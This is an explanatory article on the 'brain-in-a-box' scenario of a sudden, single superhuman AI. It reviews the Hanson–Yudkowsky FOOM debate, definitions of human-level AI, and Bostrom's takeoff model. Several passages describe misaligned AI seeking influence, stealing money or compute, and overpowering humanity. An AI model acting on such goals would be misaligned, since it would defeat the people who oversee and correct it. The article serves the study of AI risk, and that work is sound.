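# The brain-in-a-box scenario: one AI system that can do everything a human can, and what would follow

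## What the scenario says

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a single AI system suddenly reaches and then passes human ability across all tasks, ahead of all other systems and in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008. For years this was the classic picture of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and many other accounts still start from it or argue against it.

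The scenario might begin in the spring, with a research group training an AI system that is better than people at some things and hopeless at others. A few weeks later, the system can do whatever a person can do, including writing software, planning experiments, negotiating contracts and running a company. It uses those abilities to improve its own design, and before the summer is over no human expert in any field can keep up with it. Very little else has changed. Other groups' systems are about where they were in the spring, governments have passed no new laws, and most people still go to work. In the catastrophic version, the system also pursues a goal that its makers never intended, and by the time they find out, nobody can stop it.

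### Four claims in one story

The scenario makes at least four claims: one system can do everything a human can, it gains these abilities suddenly, it is far ahead of its rivals, and, in the catastrophic version, it is misaligned. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Each claim can be true while the others are false, although it is easy to accept or reject them all together.

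A single system could, for example, pick up every human ability over fifteen years, a few at a time, with competitors a month or two behind at each step. Competition in AI has sometimes been about that close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. Each model briefly led the benchmarks before the next one overtook it.

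A sudden jump in AI capability does not guarantee a single winner. If the crucial breakthrough leaks, half a dozen systems might make the same jump within a few months. A lead can also build up slowly, when one project keeps buying more computing hardware than anyone else can afford. And it can be narrow. A system might be years ahead of everyone at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else.

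Misalignment is the easiest of the four to separate from the others, since slow systems, weak systems and systems in large numbers can all have the wrong goals. A brain in a box might also do exactly what its owner wants. The worry then is that the owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and control the future.

Still, logically separate claims can support each other, and here the other claims depend mostly on suddenness. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival when takeoff begins, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival joins in near the start and the lead hardly matters, but if it lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before the rival begins. Someone who believes in a very fast takeoff therefore needs much less further argument for the claim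 that one system would be far ahead, and for the claim that the world around it would be unchanged, since the world would have had no time to change. Speed also makes misalignment more dangerous, because the makers have less time to notice a bad goal and correct it. Someone who doubts that takeoff would be fast therefore has more reason to doubt the rest of the scenario.

### What "everything a human can do" leaves open

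The scenario depends on the moment when a system can do everything a human can, but that moment is hard to identify. *Human-Level AI* (2014, last revised in 2022), a reference article by the forecasting project AI Impacts, describes the difficulties.

It is unclear what counts as matching a human at a job. Suppose machines replace all hairdressers and give haircuts that are far cheaper and slightly worse. If that does not count as matching hairdressers, then AI could push everyone out of work without ever being human-level. If it does count, it is hard to distinguish human-level AI from ordinary machines, many of which already make things that buyers prefer to a human's product. Requiring complete replacement is also a problem, because some diners may always want a human waiter, and a test that AI fails for that reason alone is too strict to be interesting.

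Then there is the matter of which human. Most of the recent literature speaks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that overlaps heavily with human-level AI, and the human in the comparison varies a good deal:

- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult, and expressly exclude the pooled knowledge and skill of all such adults together.
- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) contains a proposal to test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
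- The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had a much higher bar, the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses two bars, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years later.

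Three to six years is a long time in a story whose main events take a few weeks.

The word "everything" matters as much as the choice of which human to compare the system with. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten areas, each worth ten points, and define AGI as scoring all hundred. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 in total, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Under a definition like this, a system becomes AGI only when its weakest skill reaches human level. By then it may be far better than humans at many other skills, so the first human-level AI may in practice be superhuman.

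Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, because they want to measure a mind and not its motors and sensors. That choice suits the brain-in-a-box scenario but is much less suitable for a forecast about jobs, since nurses, cooks and electricians work with their hands.

Forecasts can depend heavily on such choices. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though a casual reader could easily take the two milestones for one. Forecasters using several methods have since moved their dates much earlier, so neither year is a good guide to current opinion.

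The last ambiguity is cost, and it may be the most useful to keep in mind. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it at human cost. A system that matched a good researcher but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would be human-level only in the first sense. It would be astonishing, but a company that paid for it would gain the work of just one researcher.

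The different consequences that people expect from human-level AI call for different meanings of the term:

- **Takeover.** "At any cost" is the relevant meaning, as it is for how people would react to the news. A system that steals money or computing time does not need to be good value. The typical adult is also a poor yardstick here, because the system would have to beat whoever tried to stop it, including security agencies and rival AI systems.
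- **The labour market.** "At human cost" is what counts, since employers compare prices. The relevant human is the ordinary competent worker in each job, and physical skill matters.
- **Rapid economic growth.** This too needs AI at human cost, and in large numbers. If the AI can only think, the physical parts of production could hold growth back.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** This is AI improving AI, so that each gain makes the next one easier to reach. Done openly, on a company's budget, it needs researchers that are cheap enough to run by the thousand. They would have to be good at AI research, and they could be bad at almost everything else.

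So the first human-level system could be dangerous before it was economically important. But AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies, and cheap AI with a few persistent gaps in its abilities could transform the economy without meeting the definition.

### Its place among the takeover scenarios

The catastrophic version of this scenario is one of several stories of AI takeover. In 2021, researchers compared seven such stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems are misaligned.

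A system is outer misaligned when its makers train it towards the wrong objective and it pursues that objective faithfully. For example, an AI trained to maximise production might keep producing until it had used up the drinking water.

A system is inner misaligned when it comes out of training with a goal other than the one training rewarded. The usual comparison is to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced a species that cares about many other things.

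| Scenario | Speed | What takes over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Sudden | One system | Outer |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Sudden | One system | Inner |
| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Sudden, over some months | Many systems | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Paul Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Outer |
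| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many systems | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One system | Either |

In both versions of the brain-in-a-box scenario, the system seeks influence because influence helps with nearly any goal, and it is capable enough to get it. Yudkowsky has been more worried by the inner-misaligned version, in which the final goal could be quite arbitrary. An outer-misaligned system would at least have a goal that people could understand and perhaps, early on, bargain over. Neither version requires the system to misread its instructions. A superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would probably know very well what people wanted, but it would be pursuing something else.

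The table also shows what each story has to assume. In the gradual scenarios, people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often despite visible warning signs, so these stories need strong competitive pressure, or something like it, to explain why nobody stops. The brain-in-a-box scenario hardly needs that, because there is no time to stop, but it does need a very steep rise in ability and a system that can get from almost nothing to control of the world. Kokotajlo's scenario is the most similar. It also ends with one system defeating all opposition, but in a world that AI has already transformed, so a single winner would not by itself show that the brain-in-a-box scenario was right.

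In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss) and to divide the probability among several explanations. One of these, labelled "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, was in effect the catastrophic brain-in-a-box scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Respondents gave it 16% on average. They gave the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like* 18% and 16%, war and deliberate misuse a combined 26%, and other scenarios about 25%.

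These figures assume that an AI catastrophe happens. The same respondents' median estimate of the overall chance of one was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). Multiplying this by the mean for "Superintelligence" gives a little under 2% for the scenario as a whole, though the result is crude because it mixes a mean with a median. The respondents also disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers on "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and the typical respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

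The respondents already worked on AI risk professionally, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. About 69% had lowered their probability for this scenario since entering the field, though perhaps only because other scenarios had come to seem more likely. The survey is decent evidence that the classic picture was no longer dominant among specialists by 2020, but weak evidence about what will happen.

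### One moment or several

Even people who think the full scenario is unlikely keep discussing its central moment, because they expect several large changes at or near it. AI could replace human researchers, so that progress no longer depends on people. It could also survive without humans and overpower them. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, these changes happen at nearly the same time and their order matters little. If it lasts years, they could happen far apart.

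In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, isolated the second of these changes by defining a self-sufficient AI population. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die, the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, power stations and robots they already have. This takes equipment as well as ability, since an AI might know how to maintain a power grid but have no robots to do it with. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, but in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk, she calls it a "pretty late milestone".

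Later in 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the route into finer stages by asking what would happen to a field's output if all the humans left. At "adequacy", the AI systems could keep working on their own, though poorly, whereas before that point output would stop. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer. Cotra applied the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from mines to chip factories to power plants. Cotra expects research to reach them first, with adequacy close and supremacy perhaps three years after it. Production follows as AI spreads through industry and factories build enough robots. Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the choice of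 milestone can double or triple the predicted wait.

It is unclear where in this sequence AI would become able to overpower humanity. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control while still relying on people for essential physical work. But if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. There could also be a period when AI has replaced the researchers but can neither take control nor survive without people. It would still depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories, and how much they could do with that leverage would depend on how long the period lasted.

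## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

The scenario got its classic form in a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008. They argued about whether one AI could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world. They debated the subject again in 2011, live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and several later essays in about 700 pages.

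Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10%. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that something of the kind was likely.

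### Who named the scenario

The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" appears in the transcript of the Jane Street debate, held on 29 June 2011. Yudkowsky used it to describe what he and his colleagues tended to imagine, and credited it to "someone else", whom he did not name: "I love that phrase, so I stole it." The phrase must therefore be older than the debate, and its author is unknown.

Yudkowsky imagined a small team of programmers who find some deep new insights, combine them with published research, and go down into their basement to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described the next step, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have invented it. In Good's "intelligence explosion", a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still.

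### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local explosion

Yudkowsky called the event "FOOM". He expected it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and to produce a system far smarter than anything else around, able to make decades of technological progress in a short time. It might, for example, get molecular nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers within 72 hours.

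Yudkowsky later said that an intelligence explosion lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is hard but not unheard of.

His main reason for expecting an explosion was recursive self-improvement, which he explained using the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest each year has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total follows y = mt. Someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest. The total then grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt).

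Yudkowsky argued that human technology already grows roughly exponentially, even though the same kind of brain has done all the work. Writing and science changed what people know, but nobody has rewritten the brain itself. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking could use each improvement to help make the next. Its progress would then either fizzle out, because each improvement helped too little with the next, or become explosive. Growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely.

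Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that fizzled was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It modified some of its own rules and improved for a while, then stopped improving. A tiny difference can determine whether self-improvement fizzles or continues, as it does in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, but keeps growing if the average is 1.0006.

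Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could calculate the course of a real AI from such equations. This is a serious gap in the argument, because it leaves no way of knowing beforehand on which side of the line a system will fall. Nick Bostrom later put the idea into a simple growth equation of his own. Hanson also objected that in a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the combined result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. It is easy to get an explosion on paper by choosing two factors that help each other and leaving out everything that slows them down.

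Yudkowsky thought a small team could start the process because intelligence depends on a few deep ideas. In 2011 he guessed that about ten were still missing, but this was only an informed hunch based on reviewing what cognitive science did and did not yet understand. He also didn't think hardware would be an obstacle. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's if someone knew how to write it.

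Yudkowsky thought only one system would get so far ahead because AI projects could share little of their progress. In the AI research of the time, each project had its own design and could use hardly anything that another project's system had learned. He argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it, but would in effect write it down in different languages. Improvements to their code would be just as hard to trade, and human brains could not use them at all. The gains would therefore stay within the project that made them, leading to a local takeoff, which happens inside a single project while the rest of the world stays far behind.

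### Hanson's UberTool and the case for a shared takeoff

Hanson opened the main round of the debate, in November 2008, with an imaginary business plan. In it, a company called UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another, and it wants millions from investors to fund repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main advances for its own toolmakers. It plans to wait until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, then expand suddenly and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

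The plan has most of the features of the AI scenario: tools that improve tools, secrecy, and a sudden appearance at the end. Most investors would still laugh at it. Hanson wanted people who believed in the AI version to explain why it was more reasonable.

Hanson also cited a real case, that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come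 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Better tools left the inventors with the same brains, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the inventing. This difference is real, so Engelbart's failure does not settle whether an AI could get very far alone, but the difference does not show that it would.

Hanson doubted the brain-in-a-box scenario because he thought a mind's ability comes mostly from its content, the many facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. He compared minds to cities. New York has many design faults, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because what makes New York good is spread over thousands of details. If Hanson is right, a clever new design that knows almost nothing would start too far behind to catch up. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more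 like a car, a machine with a specific design that does a specific job.

Content also tends to spread. Employees change jobs, companies copy each other, and products converge on common standards that make copying easier. Hanson expected the same to happen with AI, and thought a project that isolated itself would lose more by missing other people's improvements than it would gain by hiding its own. Yudkowsky replied that some organisations, such as the US National Security Agency, do keep their secrets, and that in many cases one team gets far ahead in a technology. Hanson accepted this for narrow technologies but not for mental ability in general.

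His historical evidence was three jumps in the growth of human power. When humans appeared, they displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming appeared, the first farmers spread, but roughly half of the change came from neighbours who copied and intermarried with them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, yet no single place took over the world. The gains were shared more widely each time, and Hanson thought this was largely because copying became easier. He thought another jump could come within a century and leave the economy doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. So he also expected a kind of explosion, but one in which the whole economy speeds up together.

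Hanson acknowledged that three events are a small sample, calling them a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence, where the winner took nearly everything. He complained that in such arguments each side picks its favourite comparison and refuses to argue further.

Hanson also thought that brain emulation might produce human-level AI before programmers did. An emulation is a model of a human brain, scanned in detail and run on a computer, and he expected the first within two to six decades. It would start with the content of a human mind. But in 2011 he conceded that emulations could produce something close to Yudkowsky's scenario, because an almost correct emulation is useless, so the first one that worked would be a sudden jump to human ability. If computing were cheap then, the first successful team could run huge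 numbers of them. Hanson considered this unlikely, since he expected computing to be the last of the required technologies to become affordable.

In *The Age of Em*, his later book on emulations, Hanson wrote that the basement version of the scenario looked like a "super-villain comic book plot". Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the institute that published the debate, quotes the passage.

### The jump from ape to human

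Much of the argument was about the evolutionary split between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about five million years ago, which is not long in evolution. The two brains have almost the same areas, though ours is around four times as large. Yet humans can do science, which is far more advanced than chimpanzees' use of sticks to fish for ants.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first was that evolution, which works without insight, had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, so programmers with some insight might not either. The second was that there might be a threshold at which a few last changes turn a mediocre mind into a powerful general one. He called this threshold only a light suggestion, since five million years leaves time for many changes and AI may develop quite differently.

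Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. He explained human success by culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation could start with more than the last. Chimpanzees had too little culture for knowledge to build up this way, and they could not copy human culture. He thought they were clever enough for simple jobs but failed to hold them down because, like most animals, they were unwilling to take orders. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, a remarkable ape who picked up human skills by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who did not go on to become a scientist.

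The two explanations are easier to combine than the debate suggests. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without farming or writing, so brains alone did not give them control of the planet. But no one has managed to teach a chimpanzee physics, so culture alone is not enough either. For AI, much depends on how quickly a capable new system could acquire the knowledge it lacks. An AI could read what humans had to discover, and Yudkowsky expected his imagined system to absorb a great deal from the internet. That weakens Hanson's argument from content, but it gives less support to the claim that one system would be far ahead, because a rival AI could read the same material.

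### How intelligent the AI would have to be

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion would begin, at the latest, when an AI slightly beyond human level could write its own textbooks on AI theory, because it could then improve its entire design. He thought the explosion would probably begin considerably earlier, and he did not tie it to the ability of a typical person.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky described the limit in terms of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century. Yudkowsky thought that if von Neumann could think some things through at computer speed, read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself, he could very likely improve himself to the point of superintelligence. An AI well above von Neumann's level, in Yudkowsky's view, would surely do so.

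Yudkowsky was less and less certain below that level, but he did not rule out an explosion. People noticeably less gifted than von Neumann might manage it with the same advantages. An AI might also consist of separate parts that it could test one at a time. This would make it easier for the AI to improve itself than for a human brain to do so, and the process could therefore start from a system that was in some respects less intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky warned that his uncertainty did not mean he knew AI had to reach von Neumann's level first. He also distinguished self-improvement from progress that occurs because a system's makers give it more hardware and training. Such progress might or might not bring a system to the point where it can improve itself.

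The confident part of his prediction is therefore hard to refute. An AI could match a good researcher for years without starting an intelligence explosion, and that would not disprove his claim about minds well above von Neumann's level.

### How the predictions turned out

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the side predictions that could be tested within about fifteen years of the debate. One concerned Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts manually.

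| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first? | AI written by programmers | Probably emulations | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
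| What drives progress? | Mainly algorithms | Mainly computing power and content | Hanson |
| How much does accumulated human knowledge matter? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Unclear |

Overall, the essay gives Hanson a slight lead. He was most clearly right about computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that was the breakthrough of 2012, depended on graphics chips that let its makers train a much larger network than before. The computing power used in major training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers need so much hardware because they are not clever enough to do without it. He may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against this explanation.

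It is less clear who was right about sharing between AI projects. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps nearly everybody. Some commenters on the essay objected that sharing a design is different from sharing what a system has learned. One language model can train on another's output, but it cannot simply copy the other's knowledge, and developers mostly train new models from scratch. Hanson was therefore right that improvements spread between projects, though Yudkowsky has a fair claim to be right that learned knowledge is hard to transfer.

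The evidence on the role of human knowledge depends on the type of system. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. Language models, the broadest systems, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view much better.

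Yudkowsky has admitted one large error. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had become more capable and more general, much faster and earlier, than he had argued in the debate with Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. But it also counts against part of his position, because AI grew more general for years without an intelligence explosion.

Hanson restated his view in a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He said that growth comes from accumulating innovations and, above all, from spreading them, and that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow faster than the whole. He still thought the economy's doubling time could fall from about fifteen years to two months. But he judged AI progress by how many jobs AI takes over, and by that measure he thought human-level AI could be a century away.

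That is much longer than most current forecasts, and jobs are a slow indicator because companies may take years to use what a system can already do. Hanson could be badly wrong about the date and still be right that the takeoff will be shared. Shapira's better objection was that innovations spread almost instantly inside a single superintelligent system. If progress is limited by how fast innovations spread, such a system might avoid that limit.

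### What large models do to each picture

Today's leading models need huge data centres, large budgets and vast amounts of human writing. This makes it less likely that a brain-in-a-box system would be built in a basement. A project as large as today's is hard to hide because it has suppliers, investors and customers, and its rivals use designs similar enough to benefit from anything that leaks. Accounts of gradual progress, such as Paul Christiano's, fit these conditions more easily.

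There is also evidence against Hanson's view. Yudkowsky, who admitted he might be misrepresenting Hanson, understood him to expect many specialised AIs that could do everything only as a group. But a single model can write software, translate and discuss medicine. Content has also been a smaller barrier than Hanson's city comparison suggests. Nobody had to enter it by hand, and in one training run lasting months, a model can absorb much of what people took centuries to write down.

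The data centres could even make a later local takeoff more abrupt. Yudkowsky worried in 2008 that hardware had run far ahead of anyone's understanding of how to use it for thinking, so whoever found the right idea would already have enormous computing power available. Much more is available now. Steven Byrnes, who revived the scenario in 2025, expects that idea to come from a small team developing a new kind of AI.

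In December 2008 Yudkowsky also listed some courses that AI might take. In one, programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push a system smoothly up to average human ability, while the system does little to improve itself. He thought this less likely than an intelligence explosion and said that it would count against his view to some degree. Language models have followed roughly this course for most of their history. He ruled out its continuation, in which programmers push such a system somewhat beyond the level of very smart humans and it still never gains enough insight into its own workings to set off an intelligence explosion.

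## Bostrom's 2014 account of growth past the human level

Yudkowsky expected an explosion once an AI could drive its own improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that point a name and built a simple model around it. The model covers what happens after AI reaches the human level but not when it will get there, so the takeoff could last only an afternoon even if human-level AI is a century away.

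### From the human baseline to the crossover

Bostrom imagines a graph showing the ability of the world's most advanced AI system over time. The takeoff starts when the system reaches the human baseline, the ability of a typical adult who can use the information and technology available in a developed country. Bostrom fixes this baseline at 2014, so it does not rise if people later become more capable. The civilisation baseline, the ability of all humanity combined, is higher. The takeoff ends above both baselines, at what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence.

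At some point during the takeoff, the system may pass the crossover, when its own work on itself starts to contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's work on it.

The crossover could come after the system reaches the human baseline, or before. A typical adult cannot do AI research, so a system that only matched one would contribute almost nothing to its own design. Even a system as good as a professional researcher might be one contributor among many. If a thousand researchers were improving it, it would have to do the work of more than a thousand to pass the crossover. Getting there could take a day if copies were cheap to run, or years if each copy needed its own data centre. Bostrom places the crossover within the takeoff, but a system that was brilliant at AI research and hopeless at negotiating could take over its own development before it matched a typical adult at everything.

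In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace used Google to show how far away the crossover can be. If Google makes web search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would be at the crossover only if a 10% improvement in its products made its staff almost 10% more productive.

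Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People have time to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one solution after another.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Governments can use the institutions they already have but cannot build and test new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost everything depends on preparations that people made beforehand.

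The brain-in-a-box story takes a few weeks, which falls between Bostrom's moderate and fast takeoffs, although he counts weeks as fast in a later chapter of the book. He thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, but did not rule it out.

### The formula and what it gives

Bostrom's reasoning rests on one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

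Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from the system itself, its makers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into more intelligence. The rate at which intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose intelligence starts at I = 1 and the system supplies all the effort, so that O = I. If recalcitrance stays constant at one year, then dI/dt = I per year. The solution is I = e^t, with t in years, so intelligence doubles every 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. It would double about every five days if recalcitrance were constant at one week, and about every 21 years if it were constant at 30 years. Constant recalcitrance therefore gives exponential growth, but the growth can be too slow to cause alarm.

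The curve has a different shape if recalcitrance changes during the growth. Every row of this table keeps O = I and starts recalcitrance at one year.

| Recalcitrance as I grows | Equation | I after 6 months | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Rises with the square root of I | dI/dt = √I | 1.6 | 2.3 | 36 |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
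| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 2 | Infinite | No value |

In the first row, the system gets better at research exactly as fast as research gets harder, so growth is only linear. Benthall used a version of this case in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) to argue that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. Benthall also wrote, mistakenly, that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected the easiest improvements to come first and argued that a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough to compensate.

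The last row gives faster-than-exponential growth, because each improvement adds effort and also makes the next improvement easier. Bostrom gives an example of this kind, which still counts as a moderate takeoff under his definitions. Steady outside effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months until the crossover, when the system's own effort equals the outside effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after that less than five, and the one after that less than three. Ability is a thousand times higher 17.9 months after the crossover and infinite at 18 months. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected physical limits to end such growth.

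The equation is also less informative than it looks. Grace called it true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides match. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. Doubling I could mean having twice as many equally good researchers or one researcher who is twice as clever, and the second idea may have no clear meaning.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

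A year before Bostrom's book came out, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had asked much the same question in economic terms. If an AI puts each gain in thinking ability into making the next gain, how large are the returns? He went back to the nuclear reactor, where the number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average, and described three cases:

- **k below 1.** Each further gain costs exponentially more effort, and self-improvement fizzles. A million copies of von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
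- **k slightly above 1.** AI systems join the world economy and gradually speed it up, with no single system making much difference. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **k far above 1.** The first system with lasting returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, and pulls away before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

In Bostrom's terms, Yudkowsky was asking whether recalcitrance rises faster or slower than the effort each improvement makes available. He wanted researchers to write down exact curves for the returns on that effort, so that evidence from evolution, economic growth and computer chess could rule out some of the curves.

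The reactor also shows why the length of each round matters. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many recent models use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability and k is now a constant. Growth is linear when r is 0, exponential when r is 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date whenever r is above 1. Ord showed that reaching infinity depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

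A curve can reach infinity only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI also shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, at most twelve generations would fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements have a finite total. This makes the most extreme curves less plausible. It offers little reassurance about the brain-in-a-box scenario, though, because that scenario does not require infinite growth, and twelve tenfold improvements would still multiply capability by a trillion.

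### Why Bostrom expected little resistance

Bostrom needed a separate argument that recalcitrance would be low near the human level. He thought a project might be held up by one missing insight and, on finding it, jump from below human ability to far above it. An AI might also gain a lot by reading. If it understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed, it could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If it ran on an ordinary PC, its owners could run it on thousands of times more hardware for a million dollars. Bostrom called such unused resources an overhang.

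One commenter on Grace's post asked why a system that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. Language models have since done so, and much of the overhang in written knowledge has gone. The hardware argument has weakened too. Bostrom acknowledged that the first human-level system might need supercomputers that would be expensive to duplicate, and today's data centres fit that description fairly well. The missing insight is still possible, but another commenter noted that one could say the same of almost any technology.

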